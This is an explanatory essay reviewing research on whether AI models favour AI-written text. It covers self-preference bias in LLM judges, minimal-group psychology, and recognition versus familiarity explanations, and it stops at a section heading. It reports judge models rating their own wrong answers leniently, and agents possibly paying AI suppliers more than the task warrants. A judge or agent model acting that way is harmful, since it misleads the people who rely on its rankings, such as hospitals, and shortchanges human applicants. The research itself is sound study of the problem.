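# Do AI systems favour AI over humans? Self-preference, pro-AI bias and the question of a machine in-group

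## What an in-group is, and what would show that machines have one

Research on bias in AI systems has mostly dealt with unequal treatment of different groups of people, by gender or religion for example. A newer question is whether AI systems favour AI over humans in general. It arises because language models, the systems behind chatbots, often choose AI-written text over text written by people. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024) suggests that this may be "implicit discrimination against humans in general". The choices alone don't show whether models side with AI against humans, because a model that favours AI authors could make the same choices as one that only favours a certain style of writing.

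A language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions. A judge model scores or compares pieces of text, sometimes including its own. An agent is a model that makes choices or takes actions with tools, such as picking a supplier and placing the order. A chatbot's bias matters little while people make the decisions, but it matters more when a judge model ranks job applications or an agent spends money.

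The reason to expect group loyalty in such a system is its training text. People wrote most of it, and people take sides in what they write, for their country, their profession or their football club. A model that predicts such text well has probably learned the pattern, and a prompt that mentions "us" and "them" could bring it out. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains group bias in agents this way. The study measured the agents' choices, not their training data, so the explanation is a reasonable conjecture. Because the groups in the training text are mostly human, a model would still have to class itself with other AI systems, including competitors' products, before the pattern could favour AI. The training text also contains a great deal about fairness and about machines that serve people, which works against a bias towards AI.

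### Tajfel's experiments

Social psychologists call a group someone belongs to an in-group and any other group an out-group. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) define a group as individuals who see themselves as members of the same social category, have some emotional involvement in that view, and agree to some degree on how to value the group. The members need not meet or share a goal. The emotional part is hard to apply to a language model, and experiments on models can only measure behaviour.

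It takes very little to make people behave as a group. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel reported this in his 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*. According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016), Tajfel and his collaborators planned to start with groups that had nothing at stake and add factors one at a time until discrimination appeared, but it appeared before they had added any.

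The subjects were boys aged 14 and 15. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Each boy guessed how many dots a screen showed, or said whether he preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then told him privately which group he was in, such as the overestimators or the Klee group. They said they had used his answers to place him, but they had sorted the boys at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each then divided money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group name. He could not award any to himself, and he had no quarrel with the other group.

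The boy picked one pair of payments from a printed table, where he had to trade one aim against another. Otten gives the example of choosing 11 points for the in-group member and 9 for the outsider when 12 and 11 were on offer. That choice gives the in-group member one point less and lowers the joint total from 23 to 20, but it widens the in-group's lead from one point to two. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a starker example, in which choosing 8 and 3 over 13 each leaves the in-group member with five fewer points but five ahead of the outsider.

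Otten stresses that fairness guided many of the choices, but subjects also reliably favoured their own group. Tajfel and Turner report that subjects cared more about putting their group ahead of the other than about getting it the largest sum. Otten's later review finds this only in some instances. The bias persisted in a follow-up where the experimenters made it plain that the sorting was random. An openly random group label led to more discrimination than similarity between individuals without a label. Similarity and shared group membership are therefore separate causes of bias, and an experiment can test them separately. Research on AI has to do the same, because AI systems tend to write alike.

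Critics have suspected that the subjects did what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner answer that, judging by what subjects said after the sessions, only a tiny minority had some idea of the hypothesis, and these subjects did not always act on it. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that the experiments are a poor measure of people's bias outside the laboratory, because they kept subjects from considering merit, need or past dealings, which normally guide how people share things. The concern about guessing what experimenters want is more serious with language models, because a model's training text may include accounts of Tajfel's experiments, and the model can reproduce the reported result.

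### Favouring one's own without hostility

The boys in Tajfel's experiments gave outsiders less, but this does not show that they disliked them. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that psychologists had conflated in-group favouritism with out-group derogation, although the two are separable. In-group favouritism is treating members better because they are members. Out-group derogation is treating outsiders worse, or thinking worse of them, because they are outsiders.

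Her most direct evidence comes from a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all of them rated themselves above every other group on traits such as honesty and friendliness, but the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and the social distance it kept from others was about zero. Brewer also cites minimal-group experiments in which subjects handed out negative outcomes instead of rewards. The bias almost disappeared, perhaps because people were willing to help their own group but reluctant to hurt anyone. That finding is less secure than it looked in 1999. A 2017 meta-analysis (a pooled review of earlier studies) by Pechar and Kranton, as summarised by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, found that few studies confirmed the difference between rewards and negative outcomes, and others found none.

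The difference between derogation and favouritism matters to people who deal with AI systems. Derogation would mean that a model marked down a person's work because a person did it, even with no AI competitor. If there were only favouritism, people would get ordinary treatment but miss out on any extra that AI systems gave one another. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a pattern consistent with favouritism in models that answered without reasoning first. The models adopted a wrong answer about four percentage points more often when it came from a majority labelled "AI assistant" than from an unlabelled majority, while the label "human participant" made no significant difference.

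Brewer still sees harm in favouritism. Outsiders are less likely to get help when the situation is ambiguous, or to be given the benefit of the doubt. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014), in *With malice toward none*, go further and conclude that unequal treatment comes more readily from helping an advantaged group than from harming a disadvantaged one. When two candidates compete for one job, helping one harms the other, even if nobody feels hostile. Brewer also describes what tends to turn favouritism into hostility: a sense of moral superiority, a perceived threat, leaders who exploit a division to gain power, and a society that splits into two camps along a single line, as could easily happen between AI and humans.

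### Four tests for loyalty to AI

Tajfel and Turner reserve the term "intergroup behaviour" for acts that rest on the actors' identifying themselves and others as members of different categories. An AI system may prefer AI-written text without identifying itself or others in this way. Tests of quality, breadth, membership and cost help to show whether such identification is involved, and a preference must pass all four to count as loyalty to AI as a group.

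An editor reads submissions without seeing the authors' names. She writes short, dry sentences, and she keeps accepting manuscripts written the same way. Graduates of her old university also tend to write like this. After some years her list is full of them, and a rejected author might well accuse her of favouring fellow graduates.

To pass the quality test, a preference has to remain when the options are equally good. If other readers rate two manuscripts as equal and the editor still takes the dry one, her preference passes, because merit does not explain her choice. For a judge model, researchers can control for quality with an answer key where questions have right answers and with human raters where they do not. Raters are the weaker standard because they have tastes and prejudices too, so a gap between their verdict and the model's could come from their bias or the model's.

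To be broad enough, the preference must cover AI systems from other makers and must not depend on writing style. The editor fails this test because she turns down a fellow graduate who writes lush prose and takes a stranger who writes as she does. A model that favours only its own output, or only its developer's products, would also fail, because its preference would not benefit AI systems in general. Soffer and colleagues saw signs of this kind of narrower division among AI systems. When they told models from other families that a majority consisted of GPT models, OpenAI's family, the models followed that majority about half as often as an unlabelled one.

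The membership test measures whether a judge's choices change when it learns who is an AI and who is a human. The editor fails this test too, because her choices would stay the same if her publisher printed each author's university on the manuscript. Researchers present the same texts without labels, with true labels and with the labels swapped. Let *b*, *t* and *s* be the share of cases in which the judge picks the AI-written text under each condition, in that order. If only the text matters, the three shares are equal. If only the label matters, the unlabelled picks split evenly and *s* = 1 − *t*. The difference *t* − *s* measures the effect of the label, and is positive when the judge favours the label "AI" and negative when it favours "human". In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), human raters had little preference without labels, but with labels they preferred whatever was marked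 "Human Generated", even when the label was false. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested language models under the same three conditions.

A change in judgement caused by the label alone is called attribution bias, but it does not by itself show loyalty. A judge who believes that AI text contains more mistakes, or fewer, may treat the label as information about quality. Tajfel's labels mostly avoided this problem because they were trivial, and the openly random ones carried no information at all, whereas "AI" and "human" carry a lot. A label effect is therefore better evidence of loyalty when the judge can see for itself that the options are equally good.

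To pass the cost test, a model must accept a loss to its task or to people for the sake of an AI. The editor would pass only if she took a book she thought weaker because a fellow graduate had written it. Any money she loses on her dry novels doesn't count, because she loses it for the sake of the prose. People give up money for their groups, even new ones. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) let 1,850 participants choose between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player received more. The odds of the generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group, and favouritism appeared in every country. The participants had first competed against someone from the other group for a bonus, so these groups were somewhat less minimal than Tajfel's.

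Testing whether an agent will still favour its group when it has to give something up matters even more for models, because an agent loses nothing by handing out points it couldn't have kept. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that most of the favouritism a group label alone produces in models disappears once the agent can keep the points. But it is not clear what points are worth to a model. Favouritism is easier to interpret when it makes the agent do its task worse, as when an agent told to buy at the lowest price pays a supplier more because the supplier is an AI.

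The editor passes the test on quality but fails those on breadth, membership and cost, so the charge that she looks after fellow graduates does not hold. The authors she rejected have still lost out, but they can write drier prose. Similarly, if a judge model favours AI-written text, a job applicant can have a model rewrite the application. Rewriting would not help if the judge were loyal to a group and knew who belonged to it.

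## Self-preference, and how much of it is bias

Developers use AI models as judges to rank chatbots and to pick examples for further training, because human raters are slow and expensive. The judge is often one of the models being ranked, and if it favours its own answers, it distorts the ranking. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarking. If those judges favour their own answers, hospitals could end up choosing an OpenAI product over a safer one.

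### Win rates and the order of the answers

In a paired comparison, the judge sees a question and two anonymous answers and picks the better one or, in some studies, declares a tie. Its win rate for itself is the share of pairs in which it picks its own answer. In single-answer scoring, the judge marks one answer at a time, and researchers compare the marks it gives itself with the marks it gives others. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. However, the judge may miss small differences that it would notice side by side.

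In paired comparisons, the order of the answers can also affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of judge models, gave each judge two similar answers, both by GPT-3.5, and then swapped the order. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24%, because it mostly picked whichever answer came first. A judge with this bias will seem to favour itself whenever its own answer comes first. The usual correction is to ask again with the answers swapped and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

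Zheng and colleagues also compared the win rates that the judges gave with those from human raters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Both GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues said they had too little data to tell whether the judges were biased. They added that a controlled experiment is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

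### Justified and unjustified self-preference

A win rate alone cannot show how much of a model's self-preference is bias, because a better model should prefer its own answers. If a strong model's answers were always better than a weak model's, an unbiased strong model would still give itself a 100% win rate. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines self-bias as a model scoring its own answers higher than other models' answers of equal quality, as rated by a reliable independent judge, such as a human.

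When a judge picks its own answer, the self-preference is justified if that answer is better and unjustified if the other one is. When the answers are equally good, no single choice is a mistake, but a judge that keeps choosing its own is biased.

In an example with invented numbers, a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 100 pairs and picks its own in 70. Its answer is better in 60 of the pairs, and it picks its own in 55 of those. Its answer is worse in the other 40, but it still picks its own in 15. An unrelated judge, shown the same 40 pairs, also picks the first judge's answer in 14.

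| Measure (invented numbers) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate for itself | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Raw win rate minus the share it deserved | 70% − 60% | 10 points |
| Justified share of its picks for itself | 55 / 70 | 79% |
| Unjustified self-preference rate | 15 / 40 | 37.5% |
| Excess error | 15 / 40 − 14 / 40 | 2.5 points |

Most of the raw 70% rate is justified, so it overstates the judge's bias. Subtracting the 60% that the judge deserved is better, but it lets opposite mistakes cancel. The judge wrongly picked itself 15 times and wrongly rejected itself 5 times, which leaves a difference of 10. The unjustified rate of 37.5% avoids this by counting only the 40 pairs that the judge should have lost. Even that rate includes ordinary errors, since the unrelated judge had no stake in the answers and still made the same mistake in 14 of those pairs. That leaves only one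 extra mistake in 40 pairs that self-preference might explain, and it could easily be chance.

The excess depends on the choice of comparison judge. A poor judge might have made 20 mistakes, hiding a real bias, while an excellent one might have made 5, making ordinary errors look like favouritism. Researchers can avoid this by showing the same judge wrong answers from another model and checking whether it accepts them as often as its own wrong answers.

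### Tasks with a right answer

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks whose answers they could check: 500 maths problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and programming tasks where they could run the code. The 11 judges came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and ranged in size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. To separate justified from unjustified choices, Chen and colleagues looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

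Models that did better on a task picked their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 across the three tasks. They were also more accurate judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, picked its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was the right one about 97% of the time.

When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5-72B as a judge still picked its own in 86% of pairs on the maths problems and about 73% on MMLU. The small Llama-3.2-3B did so in 33% of such pairs on the maths problems. The more capable models made fewer mistakes, but they usually still preferred their own answer when it was wrong.

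The 86% calls for some caution. It is an average that gives the seven opponents equal weight, and Chen and colleagues report 100% for five of them but only about 50% for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Weak models rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so several of the 100% figures are probably based on only a few pairs.

A more basic doubt is whether the rate measures self-preference at all. Suppose a judge misreads a geometry problem and answers 12. When it later compares an answer of 12 with the correct answer of 15, it may misread the problem again and choose 12, and it would do the same if another model had written that answer. This behaviour is harmful, as Chen and colleagues say, because the judge rewards a wrong answer, but it may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer.

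Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ran the missing control. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and recorded the probability again. If *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the worse answer, the excess for each question is

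*s*(own worse answer) − *s*(another model's worse answer).

The question, the judge and the reference answer stay the same, so a judge that errs only because the question is hard should err equally often and have an excess near zero.

They applied this control to 37,448 pairs from the set-ups of four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues. On average, 89.6% of the unjustified self-preference disappeared. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed either no self-preference or the reverse. On two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 and 23 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's.

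The share of bias that remains differs between judges and can be well over a tenth. On MATH500 the average reduction was almost 99%, but that average includes models whose self-preference fell by more than 100%, meaning they became harsher on their own answers than on others'. These models offset Qwen2.5-72B, whose excess fell only from 54 points to 20. On MMLU the same model kept an excess of 19 points and Llama-3.3-70B kept 23. Several large models therefore have a substantial bias that question difficulty does not explain, although the MATH500 figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 wrong answers.

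The control doesn't account for some wrong answers being more convincing than others. A judge might prefer its own wrong answer to a maths problem because the working looks more plausible. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacement answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's, and found a consistent but noisier pattern. Translation and other open-ended tasks have no answer key, so the researchers relied on a majority vote of other models to decide which answer was worse, which makes the evidence from those tasks weaker.

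The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason step by step before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced unjustified choices. For Qwen2.5-32B on the maths problems, the rate fell from 71% to 56%, and a version of the model that DeepSeek had trained for long reasoning had a rate of 35%. But when Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the errors that judges make about other models' answers, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase the remaining excess in Qwen models. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a judge spot mistakes in general, without necessarily making it less partial to its own answers.

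### Answers of equal quality

Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so researchers need another way to hold quality constant. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

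Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of its own answer and an equally good one, shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues recorded how often it picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they gave the same judge pairs of equally good answers from two other models, chose one of the two as the target in advance, and recorded how often the judge picked the target both times. The bias score is the first rate minus the baseline. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of about 23 points against itself.

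Of the 20 models, 8 favoured themselves, 9 favoured others and 3 were close to zero, and the simple average of their scores is under 2 points. Self-preference in this study is therefore a property of particular models, and a judge picked at random would be about as likely to undervalue its own work as to overvalue it.

The quality of a model's answers had no clear relation to its bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat and DeepSeek-V3-0324 both wrote good answers, but DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias of only 2 points. Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could recognise the better answer when the gap in quality was large. Thirteen of the 20 models did so at least 80% of the time, but most of these were still biased: six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and only three fell in between.

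A bias score near zero can also come from a judge that can barely tell good answers from bad ones. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias of almost exactly zero, but its choices nearly always changed when the order of the answers did. It picked its own answer in both orders in just 0.7% of pairs, and the baseline was equally low. On pairs with a large gap in quality, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance.

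Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove a judge's preference for a certain style, but it does not do this well. Suppose a judge favours bullet points. In pairs of answers by other models, the target has bullet points about as often as its rival, so this preference raises the baseline to 50% at most. If the judge's own answers nearly always have bullet points, the same preference can push the rate at which it picks itself towards 100%. The baseline therefore corrects for how decisive a judge is but leaves much of its style preference in the bias score. LongCat-Flash-Chat's 31 points could come entirely from a preference for the style it writes in.

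The equal scores are also open to question, because they come from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have preferences of their own. When three human experts grouped the answers by quality, their groupings matched the automatic labels in 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for pairs chosen because they were close, but some labels could still be wrong. If the two models overrated Claude's answers, for example, many of the "equal" rivals would have been better, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been right to choose them.

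Ansari and colleagues had different judges rank the same answers, so the answers did not need to be equally good. Eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. The bias measure is an answer's average rank from the seven other models minus its rank from the model that wrote it. A positive number means that the model ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did.

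All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible 7. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. The average was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. The 1.22 average is slightly too high because each outside judge also ranked its own answer higher, which pushed the others down. With eight judges, this inflates the average by about a seventh, so the corrected figure is roughly 1.07 places.

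The same data show that the raw win rate can be a very misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put it first overall. They placed its answers second on average, so its bias could not have been much more than one place, and it measured 0.97. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, which suggests little self-preference, yet it placed its answers a third of a place higher than the other judges did.

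Scores and rankings can give opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge can give every answer a low score and still rank its own near the top. Ansari and colleagues therefore rely mainly on rankings, which do not depend on how generously a judge uses the scale.

Physicians have not finished checking the answers in this study, which matters because a model may sometimes have good grounds for ranking its own answer higher than the other judges do. Giving every judge the same answer controls for differences between answers, but the model that wrote it might, for example, have drawn on a new guideline that the others missed. That could explain some cases, but it is unlikely to explain why all eight models favoured their own answers, including the two Qwen models whose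 answers the panel ranked last.

### Why the studies disagree

The largest apparent conflict is between the 86% that Chen and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-72B and the roughly 10% of self-preference that remains in Roytburg and colleagues' analysis. Most of the conflict arises because they measured different things. The 86% is the share of cases in which the judge kept its own wrong answer, while the 10% is what remains of such cases, across many models, after subtracting ordinary errors. Even before that subtraction, Roytburg and colleagues report only 54% for the same model on the same maths test, probably in part because they averaged the probability of each vote instead of counting final verdicts.

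The studies also differ on whether more capable models show more self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models favoured their own wrong answers more, and some of this pattern remains after controlling for hard questions. On open-ended requests, the excess in Qwen2.5 models rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 12 points at 32 billion. Yang and colleagues found no such trend across 20 models, but their models came from many developers with different training methods, which could easily hide an effect of size within one family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found large differences between families. When judges marked medical answers against a list of criteria, the small Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong self-preference.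 None of these studies gives reason to expect more capable judges to be fairer.

Differences in method explain less of the conflict over whether models favour themselves or others. Nine of the 20 models in the study by Yang and colleagues favoured others, whereas all eight in the medical study favoured themselves. The two studies used different models, questions and standards of quality, and no one has run both measures on the same answers. So it is unclear whether newer models favour themselves more, or whether ranking eight medical answers brings out a bias that choosing between two everyday ones does not.

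### Does self-preference pass the quality test?

A high win rate for a judge's own answers is not enough to pass the quality test. Neither is a high rate of unjustified choices in their favour, because the judge can make the same mistakes when judging anyone else's answers. Self-preference does not pass as a general claim, because some judges show none after the controls and others favour their competitors.

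Some judges do show a self-preference that is bias. The best evidence is for the larger Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.3-70B, because an answer key established which answers were wrong and these judges graded their own wrong answers more leniently. The evidence of bias in LongCat-Flash-Chat and GPT-5.6 Sol is reasonably strong, but it depends on other models' judgements of quality. The bias in all these judges is large enough to change a ranking, so a developer who uses one should add judges from other companies.

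The judges in these comparisons saw no names, so something in the text led them to favour their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, attribute the bias to low perplexity, meaning that the text is close to what the judge would have written. Other researchers suspect that models recognise their own work.

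## Why models favour their own text: recognition or familiarity

Researchers have offered two explanations for why judge models favour their own text. On the recognition account, a model recognises its own text and favours it because it is its own. On the familiarity account, a model favours text that it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and its own text is usually the easiest. Suppose the editor who likes short, dry sentences accepts one of her own old stories from among the anonymous submissions. She may have recognised the story and wanted to see it in print, or she may have forgotten that she wrote it and liked the style. Only recognition resembles loyalty to a self, because the preference then depends on who the author is.

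### The case for recognition

The recognition account comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise the same articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. They asked the model which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written.

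GPT-4 picked out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also beat chance overall, but Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones. All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. When two models judged the same pairs of their summaries, their preferences for their own added up to more than 100%, so in some pairs each model must have preferred its own summary and at least one of them was wrong.

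To find out whether recognising their own text causes models to prefer it, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a narrow task. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The researchers trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and some to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. Recognition rose in some versions and fell in others, and self-preference changed with it roughly linearly.

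The versions trained on unrelated tasks serve as controls. Fine-tuning of any kind might increase self-preference, perhaps by making a model's choices more confident. If so, a model trained to count vowels would show more self-preference without better recognition, and it would lie off the line relating the two. The controls lay on the line, which makes this explanation unlikely.

The controls do not establish whether recognition causes preference or preference causes apparent recognition. A model might rate its own summaries highly and claim to have written any text it considers good. Panickssery and colleagues checked that fine-tuning had not improved the models' summaries, and judges slightly preferred the summaries written before fine-tuning. That rules out better writing as the cause, but a model could still tend to claim good text as its own. Some third property could also cause both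 recognition and preference. The researchers describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

It is also doubtful that these models had much bias to explain before the fine-tuning. When Roytburg and colleagues ran their control on the same two collections, GPT-3.5, like GPT-4, judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than another model's.

### The case for familiarity

The familiarity account needs a measure of how easy a text is to predict. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Let *p*₁ be the probability that it gave to the first token of a text, *p*₂ the probability that it gave to the second token after reading the first, and so on. The perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is

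perplexity = exp( −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n* ).

A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by picking tokens that it considered likely. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. Their product is 0.0625, the fourth root of that is 0.5, and the perplexity is 1 / 0.5 = 2. For another text the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3125, which gives a perplexity of 4, meaning that each token was on average as hard to guess as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The same text can have a different perplexity for another model.

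Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested the account in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers from two models. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they tested as judges. It agreed with the human voters in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's.

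The researchers could calculate perplexity for six of the judges. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At a given gap in perplexity, these four chose the more predictable answer about as often whether or not they had written one of the answers.

However, GPT-4 was not among the six because the researchers could not obtain its perplexity values, so the explanation is untested on the judge whose behaviour most needed explaining. One of the four, an early open model called OASST-Pythia, also rated its own answers lower than human voters did, so favouring predictable text does not always lead to self-preference.

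Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, removed self-recognition from their experiment by never showing a judge its own text. They used models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and compared how much support different judges gave the same answers. On average, an answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge of its own family than from the others. Text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for text from other families.

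When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the estimated effect of family shrank by 61%, but a smaller effect remained. This doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the effect, because shared training data could lead a judge both to find a text predictable and to rate it highly. But they measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer, so familiarity may also explain some of the remaining effect.

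Familiarity explains self-preference less well for computer code. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal and colleagues had judges decide whether programs would pass tests. Even among the quarter of programs that a judge found most predictable, the judge was about 1.5 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. For medical answers and simple writing instructions, the same ratio was close to 1.

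### Can models recognise their own text?

Recognition cannot explain why models favour their own text if they cannot recognise it. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write 100 texts each at two lengths. Every model then read all the texts one at a time and said whether it had written each one. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, but average accuracy was 82% for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500.

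The models did no better when they had to name the author from a list of the ten: they were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In one case GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet. Some failures may therefore come from a model's outdated knowledge of itself, and the model might still find its own style familiar.

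St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models and found that they recognised their own text better when comparing two texts than when shown only one. This explains much of the conflict with Panickssery and colleagues, whose 73.5% figure came from paired comparisons. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 one summary at a time, it nearly always denied having written it. Pombal and colleagues also found much stronger self-preference when judges compared pairs of answers than when they marked single answers.

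Part of this recognition is a judgement of quality. Models in the study by St. Amand and colleagues nearly always identified their own text when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance against stronger ones. In paired comparisons, how often a model rated its own text as the better one explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it claimed that text as its own, depending on the task. Quality is not the whole explanation, though, because 21 of 23 judge models had an estimated accuracy above chance against models of equal standing on a public leaderboard.

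Models tend to claim good text as their own, which makes other evidence for recognition harder to interpret. When judges in the study by Pombal and colleagues recognised a program as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass its failures as those of unrelated models. When they did not recognise it, the ratio was 0.72. This difference seems to support the recognition account strongly, but a judge might also claim broken code because it mistakes it for good code.

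A model may also react to its own text without being able to identify it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain five models were about the next token while reading various answers, and found that each was least uncertain when reading its own. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, which would fit the finding that self-preference survives controls mainly in larger judges.

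G. and Lindsey also asked a Llama model whether someone else had inserted the opening words of its answer. The model could often tell, but it used a different internal mechanism from the one that lowered its uncertainty. Familiarity and explicit recognition may therefore be separate processes in the same model, and both could affect a judge. The experiment did not involve judging quality, so it cannot show which process produces self-preference.

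### Changing what the judge recognises

St. Amand and colleagues tested more directly whether recognition leads to preference. They trained three models to recognise their own text and then had them rank answers to 805 everyday instructions. After training on pairs of chat answers, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower than before under most of the training conditions.

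They also trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. When they trained Qwen to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model, it ranked that text 0.33 places higher. This is the best evidence that a model's belief about who wrote a text can change how much it favours that text.

A simpler possible explanation is habit. The training repeatedly rewarded GPT-OSS for choosing Qwen's text, and the model may have kept choosing it when the question changed from authorship to quality. The effect was largest when the training looked most like the judging task, as one would expect of a habit. A useful control would be to train a model to pick out Qwen's text without telling it that the text is its own.

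Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, disguised the text that models were judging. Five models compared pairs of answers to reading questions, each giving a choice and the reasoning behind it. The study focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. When another model replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms, the judge recognised the answer as its own less often and voted for it less often. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the edits had not simply made the answers worse.

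Familiarity could explain the result just as well. Replacing a word the judge chose with one it did not choose tends to raise the text's perplexity. A judge that favours predictable text would then choose that text less often, even if it could not identify who wrote it.

In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have weakened self-preference whether it comes from recognition or familiarity, but both recognition and self-preference increased. The judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with. Paraphrasing can't remove that cause, which may just be the ordinary error of misreading a passage once when answering and again when judging. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of reading question, two of the three judges showed no excess preference for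 their own wrong answers, and Llama 4 Scout showed an excess of 6.5 points.

### Changing the judge's activations

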